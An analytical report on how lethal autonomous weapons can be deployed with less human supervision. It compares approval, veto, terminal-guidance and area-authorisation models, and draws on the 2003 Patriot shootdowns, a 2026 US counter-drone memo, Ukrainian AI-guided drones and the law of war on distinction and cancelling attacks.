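# How lethal autonomous weapons could be fielded with less human supervision, and what each way means for command and law

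## What does it mean to supervise a weapon's release?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (that is, attack) targets without further action by an operator. This wording follows the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds variations of it in the definitions used by the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and other critics of such weapons. The definition is broad enough to cover both robots that nobody has built yet and equipment that armed forces have owned for decades, such as the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. In practice, the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where (*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

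Many weapons that look futuristic fall outside the definition. A remotely piloted drone does, because its pilot chooses the target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* also excludes "fire-and-forget" bombs, which steer themselves after release, and loitering munitions (armed drones that can wait over an area before attacking) when a person chose the target beforehand. An autonomous weapon can work with just a sensor and a fixed rule, without artificial intelligence.

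Supervision means what a person can still decide or stop around the moment of weapon release, when a launch, shot or detonation commits force against a target. The closest supervision is the approval model, in which a person must approve each target before it is attacked. Armed forces want to loosen this model for reasons of speed, communications and staffing. According to the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the pace of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Jamming can cut the radio link that a remotely piloted drone depends on, and for that reason a former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, concludes from the war in Ukraine that AI-enabled weapons have become a necessity. Where every weapon needs its own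 operator, the number of trained people limits the number of weapons. The Pentagon was already trying to ease that shortage with its 2005 plan for unmanned aircraft, as Deveraux (2026) recounts in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph.

### The steps of an attack

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy the radars that direct an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. The attack has seven steps: find, identify, select, decide, release, guide and assess. A person can act at each step, but the effect varies greatly from one to the next.

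Finding starts when a sensor, such as a drone's camera or a radio receiver, picks up an object or a signal. People choose where to point the sensor and may watch what comes in. Identifying the object means working out whether it is, for example, a military radar or the weather radar of a civilian airfield. Here a person can compare the picture with other intelligence, ask for a second look, or wait. Selecting means choosing this radar, out of everything the sensors have found, as the target. Deciding means judging that the attack should go ahead now, with this weapon, given who and what else is nearby. Selecting and deciding often happen together, but they can be separate steps, since software may pick out a radar and show it on a screen, and an officer may still refuse to attack it.

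Until the weapon is released, a person who refuses to proceed prevents the use of force altogether and loses at most an opportunity to attack. After release, human control depends on the hardware. The flight may last seconds for a short-range missile and far longer for a loitering munition. During that time, an operator with a working link may be able to steer the weapon, redirect it or call it off. Without the link, the weapon's own sensors and software guide it to the target. Finally, the brigade assesses what the weapon hit, what else it damaged and whether to strike again. This assessment cannot undo an unintended engagement (the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack), but it can prevent a repetition if the next weapon has not already been released.

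Machines can perform most of this sequence without the weapon counting as autonomous. According to Cherry and Johnson (2021), in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, US policy allows a "semi-autonomous" weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank the selected targets, time the shot, and home in on the target. A person must still decide which individual target or specific group of targets to select. A weapon's classification can therefore depend on one human decision, with software handling the steps before and after it, and the value of that decision depends on how much the person knows when making it.

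The borders between the steps are partly a matter of convention. In its example of Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system, the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) counts the radar's detection of an object as selection and the check on its speed and direction as engagement. In the sequence above, both would come before engagement. Such differences matter when a legal text depends on them. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025, whether "identify" belongs beside "select" and "engage" was one of the most debated issues of the week, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. With each verb that delegates add to such a list, fewer weapons do everything on it.

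### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, binds the parties to an armed conflict whatever weapons they use. Three of its rules govern how they carry out an attack, and each applies to different steps of it.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A brigade may fire at the enemy's missile radar, but not at a civilian airfield's weather radar. The rule matters most when someone identifies and selects a target.

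The rule of proportionality allows attacks on lawful targets that may also harm civilians, within a limit. An attack is forbidden if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Destroying a single supply truck, for example, would not justify a strike that the commander expects to kill dozens of people in the apartment block beside it. This judgement is part of the deciding step. Cherry and Johnson, who teach international law at the US Naval War College, call it subjective, dependent on context, and hard even for experienced commanders.

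Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take, as far as circumstances allow, to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce the harm, and giving a warning. The attacker must also suspend or cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If a school bus stops beside the radar while the missile is still in the air, an operator who sees it and can divert the missile must do so.

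That last duty bears most directly on supervision because it concerns facts that come to light late. Cherry and Johnson stress that the duty of constant care rests with the commander, not the weapon, and continues throughout the mission. But a commander who receives no picture from the weapon learns nothing new about the target from it, and a commander without a link to it cannot call it back.

### In, on and out of the loop

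The usual shorthand for supervision sorts machines by the person's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. Cherry and Johnson borrow the scheme from Paul Scharre, an American writer on autonomous weapons, and illustrate it with civilian machines. A car's collision warning has a human in the loop because it detects the danger but leaves the driver to act. In supervised robotic surgery the human is on the loop, since the robot proceeds by itself while a surgeon watches and can stop it. The human is out of the loop with a robot vacuum cleaner, which senses, decides and moves without reporting back.

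A weapon with a person "in the loop" attacks only after that person approves. With a person "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself unless the person stops it, and with people "out of the loop", it attacks with nobody able to intervene. Under the US definition, the last two are both autonomous. Having a supervisor who can stop the weapon does not change this, because the weapon needs no further action from the supervisor to fire.

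The labels are hard to apply consistently. *Warfare* classifies a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area as out of the loop, even though the commander who switched it on can also switch it off, and describes the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as one of degree. It adds that the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Iron Dome may allow for human control, but that a person is far less able to monitor and react than the machine. A right to intervene is of little use if the engagement ends before anyone has understood it. Writers also classify the same weapon differently. If a person selects the target and a self-aiming rifle chooses when to shoot, *Warfare* places the rifle under "on the loop", but by the US definitions that Cherry and Johnson set out, it is semi-autonomous and its human is in the loop.

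Deveraux objects more fundamentally that the labels describe only the final moments of a strike. People design the weapon, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it. On this view, a human is always in the loop, and the labels mislead because they cover only what happens from activation onwards. Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, formerly the US Air Force's chief responsible AI ethics officer, who says everything depends on "where we draw the loop". The objection has considerable merit. US doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which may overlap. Cherry and Johnson list four that come before mission planning and execution: setting the commander's objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing which capabilities suit them, and the commander's decision to assign forces. Planners can also restrict a weapon to a certain area, length of time or kind of target, and its battery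 sets a further limit. A weapon that hunts warships for ten minutes in an empty sea and one that hunts vehicles for ten hours over a town would both be labelled "out of the loop", though their risks are very different.

A plan can only use what the planners knew. Tan (2026) gives an example in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Aerial reconnaissance spots a particular formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has broken apart to seek cover. The people who approved the strike had a formation in mind, but the drones now encounter single tanks, which may or may not have belonged to it, in places that nobody examined before the launch. Tan is unsure whether the swarm should then have authority to search for the tanks one by one, even inside the original area,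 and thinks that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the approval.

Good planning makes such surprises rarer and less harmful, but the duty to cancel an attack exists for those that still occur, which planning cannot respond to. Deveraux's wider loop also fails to distinguish one weapon from another. If designing and tasking a weapon puts a human in the loop, then a landmine has a human in the loop too. Official use of the phrase "in the loop" is already loose. Asked about the doctrine that foresees completely autonomous systems, a Pentagon official told reporters that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to the account NDTV carried. Whether this contradicts the doctrine depends on which decisions count as critical.

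### Four ways to loosen supervision

A more informative question is what a person decides, when, and what the weapon may do afterwards. A deployment model is an arrangement that specifies these three things. Four such models involve less human supervision than the approval model, which is in the first row of the table for comparison.

| Model | What the person decides | What the weapon decides | When the person can last intervene |
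|---|---|---|---|
| Approval model | Whether to attack each target | Nothing about whether to attack; it may propose targets and home in on them | At approval, or in flight if the weapon accepts a recall |
| Veto model | When to switch the weapon on, and whether to stop it | Which targets to engage, and when to fire | Just before the shot, if there is time to react |
| Terminal guidance model | Which target to attack | How to follow and hit that target | When the link to the weapon ends |
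| Area authorisation model | The place, the period and the target class | Which individual targets to attack, and when | At launch, or for as long as a link lasts |
| One-to-many model | Which weapons or proposed targets need attention, and what to approve or stop | Whatever it may do between those interventions | When the person's attention reaches that weapon or target |

A target class is a category of objects, such as air-defence radars, within which the weapon chooses what to attack. It marks the main difference between terminal guidance and area authorisation. In the terminal guidance model, a person has picked the target, so the weapon falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, however sophisticated its steering. Under area authorisation the weapon picks the target, so it meets that definition. "That formation of tanks" lies between "that tank" and "any tank in this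 valley", and Tan's example shows how one can become the other during a flight. In a United Nations transcript of the Geneva talks in September 2026, the chair drew the line according to who had determined the group, distinguishing a formation that the attacking personnel themselves identified from a class within which the system determines the objects.

The one-to-many model describes the ratio of people to weapons, so it can be combined with any of the other models. One operator might approve every target for 20 drones, or only hold a veto over them. The words "can last intervene" need careful reading in this case, because an operator with the authority and a working link to stop all 20 may still be watching the wrong drone.

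Many weapons fit more than one row. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the Pentagon's categories because many existing weapons qualify for several of them, depending on the mode in which they operate. Its example is the C-RAM, a land-based gun system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Tan makes a similar point about the Altius and the Switchblade, two American loitering munitions. Knowing that an army owns such a weapon therefore tells us little about how closely anyone supervises it, which depends on the setting the crew has chosen, their orders and the state of their communications.

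Losing communications can change the model of supervision during a mission. For example, an operator might be watching several drones search an area for radars, able to veto each attack, when an enemy jammer cuts the link. If the drones have been instructed to return home in that case, the attack ends. If they have been instructed to continue, the operator can no longer veto attacks, and the drones act under area authorisation, on terms that someone set before take-off.

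## What happens when a weapon fires unless a person stops it?

Armed forces have used the veto model for decades in air and missile defence. People make most of the decisions before any threat appears. The crew chooses an operating mode, and commanders set rules for which kinds of object the system may fire at, where, and whether it may fire only to defend itself. The radar then follows each object it detects as a "track". Software compares the track's flight path with stored profiles of missiles and aircraft, and an identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If the track meets the criteria for a hostile missile, the system fires unless the crew, who see the track as a symbol on a screen, object before launch.

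The best-documented case is the US Army's Patriot missile system. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with it as an engineering psychologist. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, so it follows the approval model. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

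According to Deveraux, the crew of the US Navy's Aegis system sets parameters and conditions in several modes, and the system's authority to engage varies with the circumstances. Close-in guns such as Phalanx and C-RAM fire in the last moments before impact. Their crews have little to decide once the gun is in automatic mode, so the important choice is when to switch that mode on.

US policy has long required "positive human control" of automated air and missile defences. According to Hawley, nobody has ever clearly defined the phrase, and officials have been content to treat having a person at the console as meeting the requirement.

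### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and targets are harder to identify, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were advised not to use the automatic mode. They used it in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for a person to direct each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. According to Hawley, the Army became overconfident after the war, kept relying on the automatic mode, and used less experienced crews with less training.

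The first loss came at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, as a Royal Air Force Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected the aircraft. The battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not reply to an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

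The British board of inquiry found contributing failures on both sides. The battery's software identified anti-radiation missiles using criteria based on such missiles worldwide, not on the threat known to exist in Iraq, and the criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The crew also had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The aircraft's return route did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries.

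The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own targets. It is less clear how automatic the shot was. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which sounds like the approval model, but Hawley attributes both of the 2003 losses to the way the Army used the automatic mode.

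After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. The second loss happened under this arrangement. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery reported his jet to a command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, wrote in a summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Two interceptors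 destroyed the aircraft and killed White.

The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch, but according to Hawley, the officer in charge meant only to prepare. The officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", either not knowing or forgetting that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. An unofficial copy of another 2004 news report, NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, supports Hawley's version. It quotes the investigation as finding that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", in violation of the proper procedures.

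It is also uncertain what the radars detected. Central Command reported in its summary that the operators mistook the jet for a missile, but did not explain how. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference created a false track, and the interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for a missile that did not exist. Postol suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars following one object in the same mode can generate "ghost" missiles. If this happened, the second battery's report was not an independent check on the first, because the presence of two radars contributed to the error.

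Central Command blamed the Tornado's misidentification on the jet's IFF, a much narrower finding than the British one. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). In the F/A-18 case, Hawley recounts, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge for failing to abort the engagement after launch, but Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

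The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's record across the whole campaign. The system did well in its main task, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, more than 4,000 for each hostile missile. The board found that the main IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little information. It also found that a "largely automatic" operating protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. The board called for more operator oversight and control.

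Because of that ratio, a very accurate system can still be dangerous. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights. With nine real missiles, almost a third of all its alarms would be false.

### What makes a veto real?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, which is long by the standards of missile defence. The British board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had no reason to wait. Patriot crews had learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and waiting can be fatal if the missile is real. A crew that believes it is under attack can hardly be expected to decide on its own to wait, so commanders have to give it permission beforehand,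 based on how likely a missile attack is in that place.

A crew also needs information that does not come from the system it is supervising. The symbol on the screen shows how the software has classified an object, and looking at it for longer does not make that classification more reliable. The board thought the wider air picture might have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to recognise it as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The crews that shot down the F/A-18 had plenty of confirmation, but it came from another Patriot radar.

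Crews need training to use the time and information they have. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. Supervision is also tedious. The general who asked for Hawley's help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert through long quiet periods and slow to work out what is going on when they must suddenly step in, and the problem gets worse as one crew supervises more weapons. In Hawley's judgement, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he doubts that people can reasonably be expected to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

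The F/A-18 case shows that supervisors also need to know which mode the weapon is in. Keeping launchers on standby was meant to restore something like the approval model without changing the software, but this depended on everyone remembering that switching a launcher to "ready" would now cause it to fire.

In response to the losses, the Army added oversight of engagement decisions, put similar incidents into its training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not substantially longer, and that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. The technical problem also persisted. In 2018 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still listed better identification and fewer false tracks among the aims of a Patriot upgrade.

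More human control also carries risks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, allowed no launch without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get authorisation, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war, though by luck no more missiles came.

### Can a few seconds satisfy the duty to cancel?

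Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules on attacks, imposes a duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The duty applies if the target is not military or has special protection, as hospitals do, or if the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty binding on all states as customary law. The duty also covers defensive fire, because the Protocol defines "attacks" as acts of violence against the adversary "in offence or in defence".

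This duty protects civilians, not allied pilots, so the 2003 shootdowns did not breach it. But the same error could kill civilians, because an airliner with a faulty transponder might appear on the screen just as the Tornado did. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the Patriot losses alongside three airliners shot down by air-defence crews: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020. People decided to fire in all three cases, so requiring human approval does not always prevent this kind of mistake.

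On a literal reading, a very short veto can satisfy Article 57(2)(b). The duty to cancel or suspend an attack begins only when a problem "becomes apparent", and the article sets no minimum time for noticing one. Armies lawfully fire artillery shells that nobody can recall, and a Patriot operator who can abort a missile in flight has more control than a gunner, even if the opportunity is brief. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 had very little time. The interceptors destroyed it less than ten seconds after its pilot, White, saw them launch, according to his father. The Army board still thought there had been enough evidence to abort, but Hawley considers that judgment hindsight.

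The comparison with artillery is incomplete because somebody normally chooses a shell's target before firing. Under the veto model, the moments before and just after launch may be the only time anyone considers the particular target. If that time is too short for a person to notice an error, the duty is never triggered, and the attacker complies only because nobody could have known better. It would be perverse if an attacker could escape the duty just by making the weapon faster.

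A more sensible reading puts most of the legal burden on the decision to switch the weapon to automatic and leave it there. A commander who knows that airliners cross the area must plan for them in advance, through the engagement rules, the limits on the area or the choice of mode. An operator's veto can still save lives in an individual case, but a lawful deployment should not depend on an operator catching each mistake in seconds. Under this reading, commanders can also have hours instead of seconds to meet the duty to suspend an attack. Once they learn that the system misclassifies aircraft, the feasible step is to turn the automatic mode off. In 2003, commanders put the launchers on standby after the first shootdown but kept the automatic mode, and ten days later the system fired at the F/A-18.

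### From missiles at sea to drones over cities

The veto model began with defending ships against missiles, and the case for it there is strong. An incoming missile leaves seconds to respond, and failure to respond may kill everyone on the ship. The target is a machine, and there may be few civilians nearby at sea. Even Hawley, despite these criticisms, thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who insisted on handling each one. Deveraux adds that defence feels more acceptable than attack, and that many people assume a human is meaningfully supervising it. Deveraux doubts that the supervision is meaningful, given the speed involved and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

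Much of this reasoning weakens when the target is a small drone near a city. At 20 metres per second, a drone takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre, while a missile at twice the speed of sound takes less than two. A person often has time to approve the shot against a single slow drone. The argument from speed applies again when drones attack in a swarm, or when nobody notices a drone until it is close. But the sky over a city also holds airliners, police helicopters, hobby drones and other harmless objects, and bullets and missile debris fall back to the ground. Jamming avoids the falling metal but can disrupt the navigation and communications of passing aircraft.

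In a similar case in February 2026, according to The Cipher Brief, US border personnel at Fort Bliss, near El Paso, Texas, used a Pentagon laser to shoot down what they believed were drug-cartel drones but were in fact metallic party balloons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. People made this mistake, but an automatic weapon would face the same ambiguity. Classification criteria broad enough to match every small drone may also match balloons, just as Patriot's criteria matched a Tornado jet.

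Deveraux proposes a more ambitious defence for troops, a "drone bubble" of small autonomous aircraft that would crash into enemy drones. An operator would watch on a tablet and could redirect or stop them. If the unit came under attack, the commander could release the operator to fight, leaving the drones unsupervised. Planners could limit where the drones flew, but Deveraux acknowledges that telling friend from foe may be difficult. The plan could therefore remove the human veto in the confusion of close combat, when mistakes are most likely. That risk might be defensible in open country but would be much harder to justify over a populated town.

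### The US counter-drone memo of autumn 2026

The US military has been moving towards faster use of counter-drone weapons at home. Guidance signed in December 2025 gave base commanders more discretion, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* (C-UAS means "counter-unmanned aircraft systems"). Commanders may now act beyond their base's fence line and judge threats by the "totality of circumstances", as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Task Force Issues New Counter-Drone Playbook* reports, and trained contractors may operate the equipment under certain conditions.

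On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals of counter-drone systems. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as writing, "The Department will take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones." The memo covers the paperwork needed before a unit can use a system, and ExecutiveGov sets out the main changes. Lawyers should complete the weapons review, the legal check before fielding, within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Once a system has passed a safety review for a particular use, the services may order another only if a material change has introduced a new risk. Where tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or conditional approvals while they complete the longer documentation. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an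 explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an official has not responded within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, changed how completed legal reviews reach the Pentagon's general counsel. It also instructs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

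The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons once a unit has them, as the Pentagon's announcement states (reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). Those rules include section 130i of title 10 of the US Code, which governs action against drones that threaten designated military facilities and assets. Separate standing rules on the use of force allow a response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent whatever a site's status under section 130i (DoD Inspector General, 2026). The announcement also does not authorise a switch from having a person approve each shot to having a person who can only veto it. Under the memo, delivering a system counts as success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely.

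Faster approval could still weaken supervision indirectly. Under the veto model, much of the human judgement goes into the classification criteria, engagement rules, tests and training, which reviewers now have less time to examine. Officials are also under more pressure to approve than to refuse, because they must explain a refusal in writing and it goes on record as a risk. There are good reasons to consider the risks of delay, since a base without defences is in danger too, but a reviewer who wants another month to study false alarms now has a harder case to make.

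Reusing test results is sensible when the conditions match, so much will depend on what counts as the same "use case". Patriot's history shows how reuse can be risky when conditions differ, since its automatic mode came from a system built for a much emptier sky. A counter-drone weapon that performs well on a desert range may meet very different traffic beside an airport, and reviewers would need to treat the move as a material change.

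The FAA offers a partial safeguard. Under an agreement that five US departments announced in November 2026, it will assess the safety risks of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). The agencies have not published the agreement.

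## What changes when a person picks the target and the weapon finishes the attack?

Under the terminal guidance model, a person chooses the target, but from some point in the flight nobody can stop the weapon. This differs from the veto model, in which software chooses the target and a person may still be able to stop the attack. Most of the evidence about terminal guidance comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies fly first-person-view (FPV) drones. These small aircraft carry explosives, and a pilot steers them into a target by watching video from the drone's camera.

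An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link, and jammers near the target tend to break the link late in the flight, when steering matters most. The remedy is called "last-mile targeting". It is fairly standard on Ukrainian FPV drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. While the video still works, the pilot selects an object on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence launcher. The software then steers towards that object even if the link fails. The newspaper likens this to the focus tracking in a good camera.

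Simple versions lock on to a patch of pixels and can lose the target when it passes through shadow or under trees. Newer ones recognise the object and can follow it as its appearance changes. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the flight to match, but does not understand the situation as an operator does. Once the pilot has judged that a truck is military and worth attacking now, the software only has to follow that truck, and it will keep doing so even if the pilot's judgement becomes out of date.

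### How widely does Ukraine use it, and how often does it hit?

Ukrainian forces began using AI guidance widely on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range "middle strike" drones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* reports the drone maker Vyriy's announcement that the Vyriy-10, one of the most common drones at the front, would carry a guidance module as standard. Russia has similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that went into serial production in May 2025. Its developers say it strikes by itself once an operator has chosen the target.

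Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). The increase is hard to interpret without the starting number. The figure also counts hits, not attempts, so it could come entirely from fitting the software to more drones, with no improvement in accuracy.

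The best-known comparison of hit rates shows a rise from 20% to 80% in one brigade. It comes from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, makes the modules that the brigade used. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that the results were preliminary, and no independent measurement appears to be public. The brigade may also have had better drones or chosen easier targets after the change, so the software may not account for the whole increase. Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and worked poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle crossing uneven ground.

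In September 2026, the ministry ran a trial against moving targets with Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. According to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six of the seven companies passed and were recommended for procurement.

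This is better evidence than a manufacturer's estimate, but three attempts are too few to establish a hit rate. If a drone hits with probability *p* on each attempt, it has a 3*p*² − 2*p*³ chance of hitting at least twice in three attempts. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 70% of the time would pass in about 78% of trials. Six passes out of seven could easily come from drones that hit well under 80% of the time. The reported pass mark depended only on hits, so a pass does not show whether the software would stay on the right vehicle among several, or how it would behave if a civilian car pulled up alongside.

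Ukrainian units also counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands without a radio signal. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. As long as the cable is intact, the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until impact. Jamming therefore does not always force an army to give up control, at least within a cable's reach.

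### Three policies for a lost link

Before launch, someone has to decide what the weapon will do if the link fails. Under a break-off policy, it abandons the attack, for example by turning back or coming down in an empty field. This is the most cautious choice, but it lets the enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer.

Under a continue policy, the weapon carries on to the target that a person has already approved. This is the terminal guidance model. Tan writes that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could do this, although operators largely piloted them until the final dive.

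Under a new-target policy, the weapon looks for something else to attack or starts searching for a target no one has seen yet. An expert interviewed by UNN describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where the drone finds and identifies the target on its own. The same expert warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly forces. This is the only one of the three policies that lets the weapon choose its target. The operator authorises an attack within an area instead of picking a target and leaving only terminal guidance to the weapon.

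Ukraine already appears to use drones that choose their own targets. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a defence source gave that figure, covering three months, to Janes, a defence-intelligence company. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says Ukraine can launch Hornets towards "a rough target area" and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The Hornet figures therefore should not count as evidence about terminal guidance, even though the same news coverage often calls both kinds of weapon "AI-guided".

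A weapon under a continue policy can also switch to a new target by accident. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, the link fails, and the truck disappears behind a barn. A truck then comes out on the other side. If the software recognises trucks in general, it may resume the attack on a different truck, which nobody has authorised it to hit. A continue policy therefore also needs a rule for lost targets. When the software cannot tell whether it has the same truck, breaking off the attack is the only way to be sure the weapon stays within what the pilot approved.

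Public descriptions are often too vague to show which policy applies. LB.ua reported that the drone in the September trial had to lock on to the target by itself, but did not make clear whether a person had marked the target beforehand. This distinction hardly matters on a test range with only one vehicle to attack, but it does in battle. The ministry's assurance that a person decides on the function's use doesn't make this clear either. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that the military will decide whether to use the function on particular missions, and an officer can make that decision without picking out a vehicle.

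There is similar uncertainty about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that appeared in a 2021 United Nations report on Libya. Tan recounts that some analysts called it fully autonomous because it was used against convoys and retreating forces without a data link. Its manufacturer disputes that description. The lack of a link doesn't show who is right, because a drone can fly without one whether it is following an approved target or choosing its own.

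### What does the US directive require?

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy included an explicit sentence on lost communications. It required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not, if it lost its communications link, select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The January 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not include that sentence, so writers who cite it as current are out of date.

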